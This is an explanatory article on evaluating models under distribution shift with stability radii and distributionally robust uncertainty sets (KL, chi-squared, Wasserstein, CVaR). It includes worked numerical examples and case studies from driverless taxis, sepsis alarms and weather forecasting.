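# Measuring performance under distribution shift with stability radii and distributionally robust uncertainty sets

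## Distribution shift and the two questions it raises

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a data set came from and the distribution of the cases on which a model or policy is later used. A model that predicts well on the first can do badly on the second. Statisticians and operations researchers measure this weakness in advance with two families of methods. Distributionally robust methods gather all the distributions within a fixed distance of the data into an uncertainty set and compute the worst average loss among them. Stability methods start from a level of loss that the user could not accept and compute the distance to the nearest distribution that produces it. This distance is called a stability radius.

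A power cut in San Francisco is an everyday example of distribution shift. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, and occasionally request confirmation before crossing. On an ordinary day few lights are dark and the requests cause no trouble. On 20 December 2025 nearly a third of the city lost power. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and in some cases the delays added to the congestion. The company paused the service. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) described taxis that froze and caused traffic jams. The software already had a rule for dark lights, and the confirmation step had worked in smaller outages, but dark lights were much more common during this one.

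Shifts have many other causes. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a medical imaging model that works at one hospital and fails at another because the scanners, patients or imaging protocols differ. In spam and fraud detection, attackers can cause a shift by changing their behaviour to escape the detector.

### Why held-out error is a poor guide

To test a model, developers usually set aside a random part of the data, train on the rest, and count the errors on the held-out part. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same distribution. The test exposes a model that has only memorised its training cases, but it gives no direct evidence about how the model would perform on a different mix of cases.

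In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) simulated an analyst in 2015 who wants to use a US health survey to predict whether a person on a low income has visited a doctor's office in the past two weeks. Three kinds of model had almost the same test error: 14.87% for gradient-boosted trees, 15.03% for logistic regression and 15.29% for a random forest. The boosted trees had the lowest test error, but their accuracy fell substantially on survey data from later years, up to 2018, while the accuracy of the other two models held up.

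An average can also hide groups on which a model is weak. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) tested fake-news detectors and found that one was right on 88.65% of Chinese posts overall, but on 97.37% of those about the military and 75.00% of those about science. On a feed with more science posts, the same detector's average would fall towards 75%.

Hospital alarms show the same effect at scale. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed a sepsis alarm made by the records company Epic through 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. At the setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 26% of alarms were correct at a hospital in Oregon and 20% at one in Cleveland. The alarm was better at distinguishing septic patients from others in Cleveland, but sepsis was rarer there (1.8% of the encounters analysed, against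 6.4% in Oregon), so a larger share of alarms were false. If sepsis had been as common in Cleveland as in Oregon, and the alarm's accuracy on septic and on other patients had stayed the same, about half of Cleveland's alarms would have been correct. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools performed worse, and much more variably, in outside studies than in the company's figures, so a vendor's own tests don't settle how well a tool will perform elsewhere.

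### Cost, expected cost and the tail

Let P be the reference distribution, the source of the available data, and let Q be any distribution that might replace it. The loss R is a random variable that measures how badly a model or policy does on one case, where higher is worse. It can be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, a sum of money, or the total cost of waiting in a queue over a whole day. The expected loss, E_P[R], is the average of R over cases from P, and held-out error is an estimate of it. The tail of R is its upper end, the rare cases with high loss, and can be described by the probability that R exceeds t for large t.

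Shift does its damage by making costly cases more common, so the tail matters even when the averages agree. Take an invented population in which 80% of people belong to a large group and 20% to a small one. Model A errs on 5% of the large group and 30% of the small group. Model B errs on 10% of each. Let R be the error rate of the group that a person belongs to. Both models have an expected cost of 10%:

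A: 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10

B: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.10

If the small group grows to 60% of the population, model A's expected loss doubles to 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.20, while model B's stays at 0.10.

The comparison between the two models depends on how R is defined. If R were 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, it would equal 1 in 10% of cases for both models, and its distribution would be the same for both. What counts as one case also matters. During the San Francisco outage, one car's delay depended on how many others were waiting for an answer, so a single crossing is too small a unit. If one case were an hour of the whole fleet's operation, R would include the effect of the backlog.

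### Reweighting the cases already seen

Measuring the size of a shift requires a distance between P and Q. One approach keeps the same cases and changes how often each occurs. The likelihood ratio L = dQ/dP is how many times as common a case is under Q as under P. In the example, it is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for each person in the small group and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for each person in the large one. Weighting each case by L turns an average under P into an average under Q, so E_Q[R] = E_P[L·R].

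The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(Q||P), is the average under Q of the logarithm of L. For a population made up of groups, with shares p before the shift and q after it, this is the sum of q ln(q/p) over the groups, the form used in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (2026), a paper on decisions under uncertain prior beliefs. For a group that rises from 20% to 60%:

D(Q||P) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) = 0.6 ln 3 + 0.4 ln 0.5 = 0.659 − 0.277 = 0.38 nats

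A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. Using a formula that Namkoong and colleagues give for bell curves, moving the mean by one standard deviation without changing the spread produces a divergence of 0.5 nats. The order of the arguments matters, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary geometric sense. The reverse shift, from 60% back to 20%, has a divergence of 0.33 nats.

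KL belongs to a larger family, the f-divergences. Each one averages f(L) under P, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so a case whose frequency stays the same adds nothing. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, lists the common choices. Applied to the rise from 20% to 60%, three of them give quite different numbers:

| Divergence | f(t) | Value for 20% → 60% |
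|---|---|---|
| KL | t ln t − t + 1 | 0.38 |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 1.00 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | 0.40 |

Total variation is the easiest to interpret because it is the largest change in the probability of any event, here 40 percentage points. Chi-squared squares the change in frequency, so it puts much more weight on cases that become many times more common. A phrase like "a shift of size 0.4" therefore means little unless the reader knows which divergence was used.

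Reweighting cannot add cases that have zero probability under P. Suppose that a third group has no members under P and makes up 1% of the population under Q. Its term in the KL sum is 0.01 ln(0.01/0), which is infinite, so the whole divergence is infinite. If P instead produces the group once in a million cases, raising its share to 1% requires a divergence of only 0.08 nats, far less than the shift in the worked example. In practice P is often just a sample, and then reweighting cannot add any case missing from the sample.

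Record-breaking weather is one example. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts for 2022 against local monthly records from 1979 to 2021. They note that a climate distribution built directly from those years gives zero probability to anything beyond its own record. Reweighting the old days cannot produce a day hotter than the hottest of them.

Whether a model fails on such days is a separate question, and researchers in this field disagree about it. Zhang and colleagues found that AI models which issue a single forecast underestimate both how often records fall and by how much. Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI systems that issue a range of possible outcomes. Scored against a standard reconstruction of past weather, these systems beat the leading physics-based system on heat and cold records at almost every lead time and margin, although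 their advantage on wind shrank for the more extreme records. An infinite divergence therefore means that reweighting cannot assess a model in that region, and is not evidence that the model will do badly there.

Namkoong and colleagues accept the limit but think it is mild for their purposes, because they reweight the costs and not the full descriptions of the cases. For example, a blackout across a third of a city may be new even if the twenty-minute delay it causes is familiar. This seems right as long as the new situation costs no more than something P already produces. If the costs exceed that, the limit applies again, since no reweighting can raise the average above the highest cost under P.

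### Moving cases to new values

The other approach to distance lets the values of the cases change. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, call this data corruption, and they call a change in the cases' weights a sub-population shift. Their examples of corruption include street noise in speech recognition, rounding errors in finance, and images that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier.

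Optimal transport measures such changes. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains it with two piles of sand, one shaped like P and the other like Q. The user sets how much effort it takes to move a grain from one place to another, and the optimal transport distance is the least total effort needed to turn the first pile into the second. If the effort is the distance the grain travels, the result is a Wasserstein distance. If it is a power of that distance, the matching root of the total is a Wasserstein distance.

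Suppose the hottest 1% of days in a record all reached 40°C, and under Q these days reach 43°C while the rest are unchanged. The optimal transport plan moves 1% of the probability mass by three degrees, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 degrees. The KL divergence is infinite. The total variation distance is 0.01, but it would also be 0.01 if those days reached 400°C.

Telling near from far requires somebody to decide how far apart any two cases are. This is easy for temperatures. For the two groups in the earlier example, 40% of the population has to move from the large group to the small one, so the size of the shift is 0.4 times the distance between the groups, and there may be no natural figure for that distance. A patient record is harder still, since it mixes age, blood pressure and postcode. Blanchet and colleagues use the squared distance between the inputs, but make the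 distance infinite if the correct answer changes, so that only the inputs can move. KL divergence doesn't require anyone to choose a distance, and the rise from 20% to 60% is 0.38 nats whether the two groups are nearly alike or have nothing in common.

### The two questions

With a cost and a distance in hand, one can ask about the fragility of a model in two ways:

- How bad can it get within a shift of this size?
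- How large a shift makes it this bad?

For the first question, the user chooses a radius ρ, the largest distance from P to guard against. The answer is the worst-case loss W(ρ), the highest expected cost over all distributions within that distance. For the second question, the user chooses a threshold y, the expected cost beyond which performance is unacceptable. The answer is the stability I(y), the smallest distance from P at which expected cost reaches y. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) treats the two as separate approaches to evaluation.

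Model A from the earlier example illustrates both questions, if only the shares of the two groups can change. Its worst error rate within 0.38 nats is 20%, because a shift of that size is just enough for the small group to reach 60% of the population. The smallest shift that brings its error rate to 15% is 0.10 nats, which raises the small group's share to 40%. Model B's worst error rate is 10% at any radius, so no shift in the shares brings it to 15%.

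In both cases the user has to supply data from P, a definition of R and a choice of distance, plus either a radius or a threshold. A radius is in the units of the distance, such as nats, and choosing one requires a view of how far conditions may change. A threshold is in the units of the loss, such as wrong predictions, minutes of delay or dollars, and choosing one requires a view of how much loss is tolerable. A user who sets a radius gets back a worst-case loss, and still has to judge whether, say, a 20% error rate is acceptable. A user who sets a threshold gets back a stability, and still has to judge whether, say, 0.10 nats is large or small. In *The s-value* (2021), Gupta and Rothenhäusler compute the smallest KL shift that would reverse the sign of a statistical finding. They make the judgement of whether that shift is large or small depend on the shift one expects between the setting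 of the study and the setting where its result will be used.

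## Worst-case loss over an uncertainty set of fixed size

With KL divergence as the distance, the worst-case loss within a radius ρ is

W(ρ) = sup of E_Q[R] over all Q with D(Q||P) ≤ ρ

Here sup stands for supremum, the smallest number that none of these expected losses exceeds. At ρ = 0 the set contains only P, so W(0) is the ordinary expected loss. As ρ grows, W(ρ) rises, quickly at first and then more slowly, towards the highest loss that P can produce. Model A from the earlier example errs on 5% of a large group and 30% of a small one. Its worst-case loss reaches its maximum of 30% at ρ = 1.61 nats, where the small group makes up the whole population.

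### Reducing the search to one number

The definition involves a search over infinitely many distributions, but a short argument reduces it to a search over a single number λ. For any λ > 0, let Q_λ be the exponential tilt of P, which reweights each case in proportion to exp(λR). Its likelihood ratio is exp(λR)/E_P[exp(λR)]. For any other distribution Q, the definition of KL divergence then gives

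D(Q||P) = D(Q||Q_λ) + λE_Q[R] − log E_P[exp(λR)]

The term D(Q||Q_λ) is never negative, so dropping it leaves an inequality. If Q also lies within the radius, then D(Q||P) ≤ ρ, and rearranging gives

E_Q[R] ≤ (ρ + log E_P[exp(λR)]) / λ

This holds for every Q in the set and every λ > 0, so the lowest value of the right-hand side is an upper bound on W(ρ). If some tilt lies at a divergence of exactly ρ, that tilt turns both inequalities into equalities, and the bound is exact. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* proves the equality in general for ρ > 0. The result is the dual formula

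W(ρ) = inf over λ > 0 of (ρ + log E_P[exp(λR)]) / λ

where inf, or infimum, is the counterpart of sup for minimisation.

The formula is the sum of two terms. In the first, log E_P[exp(λR)]/λ, the exponential gives high-loss cases extra weight, and the logarithm and the division by λ return the result to units of loss. This term rises from near the plain average when λ is small to near the highest possible loss when λ is large. The second term, ρ/λ, is the allowance for shift, and it shrinks as λ grows. The best λ minimizes the sum. At this λ, the worst-case loss rises at a rate of 1/λ per extra nat of radius.

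For model A at 0.38 nats, the best λ is 7.17. The two groups' error rates differ by 0.25, and exp(7.17 × 0.25) = 6, so the tilt multiplies the small group's weight by 6 relative to the large group's. The weights become 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for the small group and 0.8 for the large one, which gives the small group a 60% share. The formula gives (0.38 + 1.05)/7.17 = 0.20, the worst-case error rate found earlier.

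KL divergence is unusually convenient here. The duals of other f-divergences generally have a second variable, which enforces that probabilities sum to one. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) shows that, for KL, the best value of this variable has a closed form, and substituting it leaves only λ. The tilt also depends only on R, so a list of R values is enough to compute W(ρ).

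The formula requires E_P[exp(λR)] to be finite for some positive λ. If the tail of R is heavier than exponential, as with a lognormal loss, the expectation is infinite for every λ > 0, and W(ρ) is infinite however small the radius. A user with such losses has to cap them or choose another uncertainty set.

### Two systems with bell-curve costs

Suppose that an operator has to choose between two systems, both with normally distributed delays. System A has a mean delay of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 4. System B has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2. (They are separate from models A and B above.)

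For a normal cost with mean μ and standard deviation s, log E_P[exp(λR)] equals λμ + λ²s²/2. The dual formula then minimises μ + ρ/λ + λs²/2. The minimum is at λ = √(2ρ)/s, and its value is

W(ρ) = μ + s√(2ρ)

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* credits this result to Hu and Hong. The worst-case distribution is the same bell curve moved to the right.

| Radius ρ (nats) | √(2ρ) | Worst-case delay, system A | Worst-case delay, system B |
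|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 11.8 | 12.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 18.0 | 16.0 |

System A looks better at any radius ρ below 0.5, and system B looks better at any radius above 0.5. The operator's data on the two systems don't change, so the ranking depends only on the choice of ρ.

The same formula is approximately correct for other distributions when the radius is small, because log E_P[exp(λR)] is then close to its value for a normal distribution. Model A's group error rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The formula gives a worst-case error rate of 14.6% at 0.10 nats, where the exact value is 15%, and 18.7% at 0.38 nats, where the exact value is 20%.

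A chi-squared ball gives a similar expression. A dual representation in the same survey implies that the expected loss can rise by at most s√ρ within a chi-squared radius of ρ. The rise from 20% to 60% has a chi-squared size of 1.00. At that radius, the limit for model A is 10 percentage points, and the shift raises its expected loss by exactly that amount.

### Subpopulations and conditional value-at-risk

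Most people find population shares easier to interpret than nats. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) fixes a share α and defines the uncertainty set as all subpopulations that make up at least that share of P. Equivalently, the set contains every Q whose likelihood ratio L is at most 1/α. With α = 20%, no case can become more than five times as common as it is under P.

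The worst subpopulation of this size consists of the costliest α of cases. Its average cost is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a standard measure of tail risk in finance, and it too has a one-dimensional dual:

CVaR_α = inf over η of η + E_P[(R − η)+]/α

The notation (R − η)+ means the excess of R over η, or zero if R is below η. No subpopulation can do worse because, for any η, the average of R under Q is at most η plus the average excess under Q. Since L ≤ 1/α, that average excess is at most 1/α times the average excess under P. Equality holds when η is the value of R that only the worst α of cases exceed. For model A with α = 1/3, that value is 0.05 and the formula gives 0.05 + 3 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.20. The shift that triples the small group again produces this worst case.

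A subpopulation of share α has a KL divergence from P of at most ln(1/α), because L never exceeds 1/α. The KL ball of radius ln(1/α) therefore contains all of these subpopulations, and its worst case is at least as high as CVaR. It can be much higher, because the KL constraint limits only the average of log L, so L can exceed 1/α in individual cases. For model A with α = 1/3, the matching radius is 1.10 nats and the worst-case error rate is 27%, compared with a CVaR of 20%.

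In finance, the worst-case loss over a KL ball of radius −ln α is called the entropic value-at-risk at level α. Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) use this identity in *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*. According to *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018), Ahmadi-Javid introduced the entropic value-at-risk as the tightest upper bound that Chernoff's inequality can give on both CVaR and value-at-risk, the level that the loss exceeds with probability α. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) ranks value-at-risk lowest, then CVaR, then the entropic version. For system A at α = 5%, they are 16.6, 18.3 and 19.8 minutes, respectively.

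The ranking of the two systems under CVaR also reverses as α changes. System A has the lower CVaR when α is above about 38%, and system B has the lower CVaR when α is below that.

CVaR is finite whenever the average of R is finite, so it can be used even for many losses where the KL formula gives no finite value. The total variation worst case at radius ρ takes the share ρ of cases with the lowest loss and gives them all the highest possible loss. If the loss has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, this worst case, by contrast, is infinite at any positive radius.

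### Moving cases within a Wasserstein ball

*Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) replaces the KL ball with a ball in optimal transport distance, of which the Wasserstein ball is a special case, so that the bound also covers distributions that reweighting cannot produce. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer models its reserves with Brownian motion, a continuous random path, because the probability of ruin is then easy to compute. Real reserves move in jumps and straight lines, so their KL divergence from the model is infinite even when the two look almost alike.

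Let X be the full description of a case and write its loss as R = ℓ(X). Let c(x, x′) be the charge for moving a case from x to x′. The set contains every distribution that moves with an average charge of at most ρ can produce from P. Its worst case is

W(ρ) = inf over γ ≥ 0 of γρ + E_P[φ(X)]

φ(x) = sup over x′ of ℓ(x′) − γc(x, x′)

The inner maximisation takes one case x and finds the altered version x′ with the highest loss after subtracting a penalty for its distance from x. The penalty per unit of distance is γ. When γ is high enough, the penalty for any move is at least as large as the increase in loss, so φ(x) is just the loss on the original case. When γ is low, the maximum can be at a distant x′ with a much higher loss. In the outer minimisation, γρ has the same role as ρ/λ in the KL formula.

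Blanchet and Murthy prove the upper bound in a few lines. By construction, ℓ(x′) is at most φ(x) + γc(x, x′) for every pair of cases. Averaging this inequality over any plan whose average charge is at most ρ bounds the expected loss after the move by E_P[φ(X)] + γρ. They then prove that the smallest such bound over γ equals the worst-case expected loss, in a setting general enough to include whole random paths.

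In some cases the answer is simpler still. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that if the charge is the distance moved, cases can move anywhere, and the loss is convex with a maximum slope of K, then

W(ρ) = E_P[ℓ(X)] + ρK

Suppose every degree above 30°C costs a power company 2 million dollars a day. The slope is 2, so at a radius of 0.03 degrees the worst-case expected cost is 0.06 million dollars above the average. The earlier shift, which took the hottest 1% of days from 40°C to 43°C, has exactly this size and effect, as does a shift that takes 0.01% of days from 40°C to 340°C. A Wasserstein ball limits only the average distance that cases move, so it allows absurd values if they are rare enough, unless the user restricts the range of values.

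Ganguly and Křetínský tested a case where P gives a disaster zero probability. They raised the loss in the disaster from 50 to 1,000. The KL worst case did not change, because reweighting cannot give the disaster any probability when P gives it none. The Wasserstein worst case, at a fixed radius, rose by 807.5. That is 85% of the increase in the loss, so over this range the worst-case distribution gave the disaster an average probability of 85%. Ganguly and Křetínský present this as a reason to prefer the Wasserstein ball for safety. The result also shows how much the Wasserstein worst case depends on the distances between cases, because a disaster close to cases that P covers can dominate it even if nobody has seen that disaster happen.

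The worst case also depends on what is moved. If an operator measures distance between the delays themselves, the slope is 1 and the worst-case delays are 10 + ρ for system A and 12 + ρ for system B. System A then has the lower worst-case delay at every radius, and its larger spread has no effect on the comparison. A Wasserstein ball is more informative when the moves apply to the inputs, because a model whose output changes sharply with small changes in its inputs has a steep loss. However, this requires knowing the loss on cases that are not in the data, including the right answer for each altered case.

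### Coherent risk measures

A risk measure turns a random loss into a single number. In 1999 Artzner and colleagues called a risk measure coherent if it has four properties:

- If one loss is never higher than another, its risk is no higher either.
- Adding a fixed sum to a loss adds the same sum to its risk.
- Doubling a loss doubles its risk.
- The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

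Value-at-risk breaks the last rule. For example, if two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100, the value-at-risk of each loan alone is zero at the 5% level. The chance that at least one of them fails is 7.8%, so the value-at-risk of the pair is 100.

Every worst-case loss over an uncertainty set is coherent, because an ordinary expected loss has all four properties and taking the highest value over many distributions preserves them. The last property holds because the worst case for the sum of two losses uses one distribution for both, while their separate worst cases can use different distributions, so the worst-case sum is at most the sum of the worst cases. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains that the converse also holds, so any coherent risk measure that satisfies a mild continuity condition is the worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions. A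 bank that adopts CVaR at 5% and an engineer who guards against every subpopulation of at least 5% are therefore doing the same calculation. Choosing a coherent risk measure amounts to choosing which shifts to guard against, even for someone who thinks only about attitudes to risk.

### Training against the worst case

So far we have used W(ρ) to evaluate a fixed model. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) uses it to choose the model. For a model with parameters θ and loss R_θ, ordinary training minimises E_P[R_θ], while DRO minimises the worst case of E_Q[R_θ] over distributions Q in the uncertainty set.

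The dual formulas make this practical because they turn a min-max problem over models and distributions into a single minimisation. With a KL ball, the developer minimises (ρ + log E_P[exp(λR_θ)])/λ over θ and λ, and each training step weights the cases in proportion to exp(λR_θ). With CVaR, only cases whose loss exceeds η affect the step. Both methods train the model mostly on cases where its current loss is high.

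*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses a Wasserstein ball but fixes the distance penalty γ instead of the radius. Its algorithm draws a training case, alters it by gradient steps to raise the loss minus the distance penalty, and then updates the model on the altered case. If the loss is smooth and γ is high enough, this penalized loss has a single peak, so the best alteration is easy to find. With a low γ, or with the piecewise-linear units common in neural networks, finding it can be intractable, so the guarantee covers only small to moderate shifts. The method took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

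Robust training tends to reduce average accuracy, since the model with the lowest worst-case loss usually doesn't have the lowest average loss. A small example shows how this reduction grows. Suppose a forecaster must announce the same probability of rain every day in a place where it rains on 20% of days. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 on a wet day and 0 on a dry day. Only the frequency of rain can shift.

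| Radius (nats) | Robust forecast | Its average loss under P | Its worst-case loss | Worst-case loss of the 20% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.10 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.22 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

At a radius of 0.22 nats, the set includes a climate in which it rains on half of all days. At this radius and any larger one, a forecast of 50% minimizes the worst-case loss. This forecast has the same loss whether or not it rains, and it makes no use of the record. If the climate does not change, it raises the average loss by more than half without any benefit.

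*Distributionally Robust Optimization* cites a similar limit in investment, a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal on portfolios chosen against a Wasserstein ball. As the radius grows without bound, the best choice is to divide the money equally among all the assets, whatever their past returns. Ganguly and Křetínský describe the same problem with a drone whose controller always assumes the worst wind. The drone keeps hovering after the air has calmed, and its operators switch it off.

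Li and colleagues argue that the uncertainty sets used in DRO are chosen for mathematical convenience, are hard to interpret, and often produce overly conservative models. They therefore use the worst-case calculation only to evaluate models trained by other means. This avoids most of the harm from an oversized set, because in evaluation such a set only produces a pessimistic estimate, which the user can compare with estimates at smaller radii or disregard, whereas in training it makes the model less accurate for every user, even if no shift occurs.

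## How the size of the uncertainty set is chosen

The ranking of systems A and B reverses at a radius of 0.5 nats, so an operator choosing between them needs a reason to set ρ above or below that value. Many published rules derive ρ from the sample size. These rules account for the difference between a sample and its population, but assume that the population will not change. Other rules base ρ on how much performance is given up for robustness, or on how far conditions have shifted in the past.

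### Confidence that the bound holds

Suppose an analyst has n independent cases and wants a bound on the true expected loss that holds with 95% confidence. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, centre the uncertainty set on the sample and work out how large it has to be. For KL divergence, their radius is

ρ = 3.84/(2n)

The square of a standard normal variable is below 3.84 with probability 95%. With this radius, the lowest and highest expected losses in the set form a two-sided 95% confidence interval when n is large. An analyst who needs only the upper limit can replace 3.84 with 2.71.

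The formula for normally distributed losses shows why this works. The largest expected loss in a small KL ball of radius ρ is about s√(2ρ) above the expected loss at its center, where s is the standard deviation of the loss. Substituting the chosen radius gives s√(3.84/n), or 1.96s/√n, which is the margin of error in a textbook 95% confidence interval. Unlike the textbook interval, the robust one needs no separate estimate of the variance, and its lower limit cannot be negative if losses cannot be. The method also gives an interval for the lowest expected loss that any model in a class can achieve, provided that only one model achieves it. If successive cases depend on each other, as delays in a queue do, 3.84 needs a correction.

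The 95% applies only to the expected loss. The set usually does not contain the true distribution, because the true distribution includes values missing from the sample.

One common rule makes the radius of a Wasserstein set large enough that the set contains the true distribution with 95% probability. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, calls this radius safe but not necessarily tight. If m numbers describe each case and m is above 2, the radius shrinks in proportion to n to the power −1/m, where n is the number of cases in the sample. With ten numbers per case, halving the radius therefore takes 1,024 times as much data.

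Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, get a smaller radius by placing a weaker requirement on the uncertainty set. In a regression, each distribution in the set has its own best-fitting coefficients. They choose the smallest radius at which, with 95% probability, the true coefficients fit best under at least one distribution in the set. To find it, they define a profile function, which gives the smallest transport distance from the sample to any distribution under which given coefficients fit best. The radius is the 95th percentile of this function's value at the true coefficients, which they approximate for large samples.

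The method gives an explicit answer for the square-root LASSO, a regression that penalises large coefficients. Fitting it is equivalent to minimising the worst-case squared error over a transport ball, and the weight on the penalty is the square root of the radius. With d predictors and a confidence level of 1 − α, they recommend

penalty weight = π/(π − 2) × Φ⁻¹(1 − α/(2d)) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At 95% confidence and n = 1,000, the weight is 0.24 for 10 predictors and 0.35 for 1,000 predictors, so the number of predictors matters far less than under the rule that covers the whole distribution. On simulated and real data, this choice performed about as well as cross-validation.

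### The probability of disappointment

*From Data to Decisions* (Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2021) instead bases the radius on how fast the probability of underestimating a decision's expected cost should fall as the sample grows. A decision maker predicts the expected cost from n independent cases, and is disappointed if the true expected cost is higher. A prediction equal to the sample average disappoints about half the time, even in a very large sample. Adding any fixed margin makes the probability of disappointment fall exponentially with n. The decision maker chooses the rate of this fall, r, which is also the radius of the uncertainty set.

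If each of n cases has one of d possible outcomes and the radius is r, the probability of disappointment is at most (n + 1)^d × exp(−rn). Without the first factor, keeping this probability to at most β takes about ln(1/β)/r cases. For β = 5% and n = 1,000, that gives a radius of 0.0030 nats. With ten outcomes, the full bound requires a much larger radius of 0.072 nats.

Van Parys and colleagues also prove that their method is the least pessimistic one with this guarantee. If a method predicts a lower cost, even for one possible sample, then under some distribution its probability of disappointment falls more slowly than the chosen rate. This is a strong argument for KL sets, but it assumes that the cases are independent draws from the same distribution that will generate the future costs.

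The theorem also requires the set to be defined by D(P||Q), where P is the sample distribution, which reverses the direction of divergence used so far. Such a set includes distributions with outcomes that the sample lacks. At a radius of r, an unseen outcome can have a probability of up to 1 − exp(−r), which is 0.3% at 0.0030 nats. This agrees with the "rule of three" in statistics, which states that an event that did not occur in n cases has a probability of at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

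### Cross-validation

Machine-learning developers can choose a radius by trial, as they often do with other settings. They fit the model at several radii on part of the data, score each version on the rest, repeat this with other splits, and keep the radius with the lowest average loss. This tailors the radius to the particular data and decision, and nobody has to pick a confidence level, but it requires a new fit for each radius on each split.

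Cross-validation protects against overfitting, and it selects a positive radius only if that radius improves the average on cases from the same distribution. When the splits are random, the score, like held-out error, does not measure the effect of shift. Developers get a more relevant score by holding out whole years or hospitals, because each test then includes a shift that really happened.

### Sampling error and shift

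At n = 1,000, the radius 3.84/(2n) is 0.0019 nats. Moving the mean of a normal cost by k standard deviations takes k²/2 nats, so this radius covers a move of 0.06 standard deviations. A move of one standard deviation takes 0.5 nats, about 260 times as much. The formula gives a radius that large only when n is about four, which is far too small for its large-sample argument to apply.

In the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues, the sepsis rate was 6.4% in Oregon and 1.8% in Cleveland. This real shift from Oregon's rate to Cleveland's measures 0.024 nats, about 13 times the radius for 1,000 cases. The table shows what each radius allows for system A's delays, which have a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, and for a group that starts at 20% of the population.

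| Source of the radius | Nats | Move in a normal mean (standard deviations) | Worst-case delay, system A (minutes) | Largest share of the 20% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence, n = 100,000 | 0.000019 | 0.006 | 10.02 | 20.2% |
| 95% confidence, n = 1,000 | 0.0019 | 0.06 | 10.25 | 22.5% |
| Sepsis rate, Oregon to Cleveland | 0.024 | 0.22 | 10.9 | 29% |
| Mean moves by one standard deviation | 0.5 | 1 | 14.0 | 66% |

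More data from Oregon would shrink the confidence radius but would not make Cleveland any more like Oregon. A "95% robust" bound based on 3.84/(2n) therefore accounts for sampling error but for almost no change in conditions. With this radius, system A ranks above the other system at any realistic sample size.

A user can allow for both sampling error and shift in a Wasserstein set by adding together a radius for each. This works because, by the triangle inequality, the distance from the sample to a new distribution is at most the distance from the sample to the population plus the distance from the population to the new distribution. In the same way, Guo adds the error of a forecasting model to the error from simplifying its output. KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the sum of two KL radii may not cover sampling error and shift together.

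### The mean-sensitivity frontier

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, object to fixing a confidence level such as 95% without looking at the data or the decision. They also object to cross-validation on the average alone, because the main benefit of robustness is to reduce the variance of the outcome. When the sample is large and the set is small, enlarging the set reduces this variance roughly in proportion to a robustness parameter δ, while the average worsens roughly in proportion to δ². The first increase in robustness therefore reduces the variance with little harm to the average, while later increases harm the average more and reduce the variance less.

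Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, give a general method for choosing the radius. They define the worst-case sensitivity of a decision as the rate at which its worst-case cost rises as the radius of the uncertainty set increases from zero. For KL and other smooth f-divergences, sensitivity is the standard deviation of the cost, up to a constant that depends on the scaling. For total variation, it is the gap between the highest and lowest possible cost. Solving the robust problem at many radii and plotting each decision's average cost against its sensitivity gives the mean-sensitivity frontier. The user picks a point on this curve, which fixes the radius.

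Systems A and B form a frontier with only two points. Switching from A to B adds 2 minutes to the average delay and reduces the standard deviation by 2 minutes. An operator who accepts this exchange has in effect chosen a radius above 0.5 nats without having to specify one directly.

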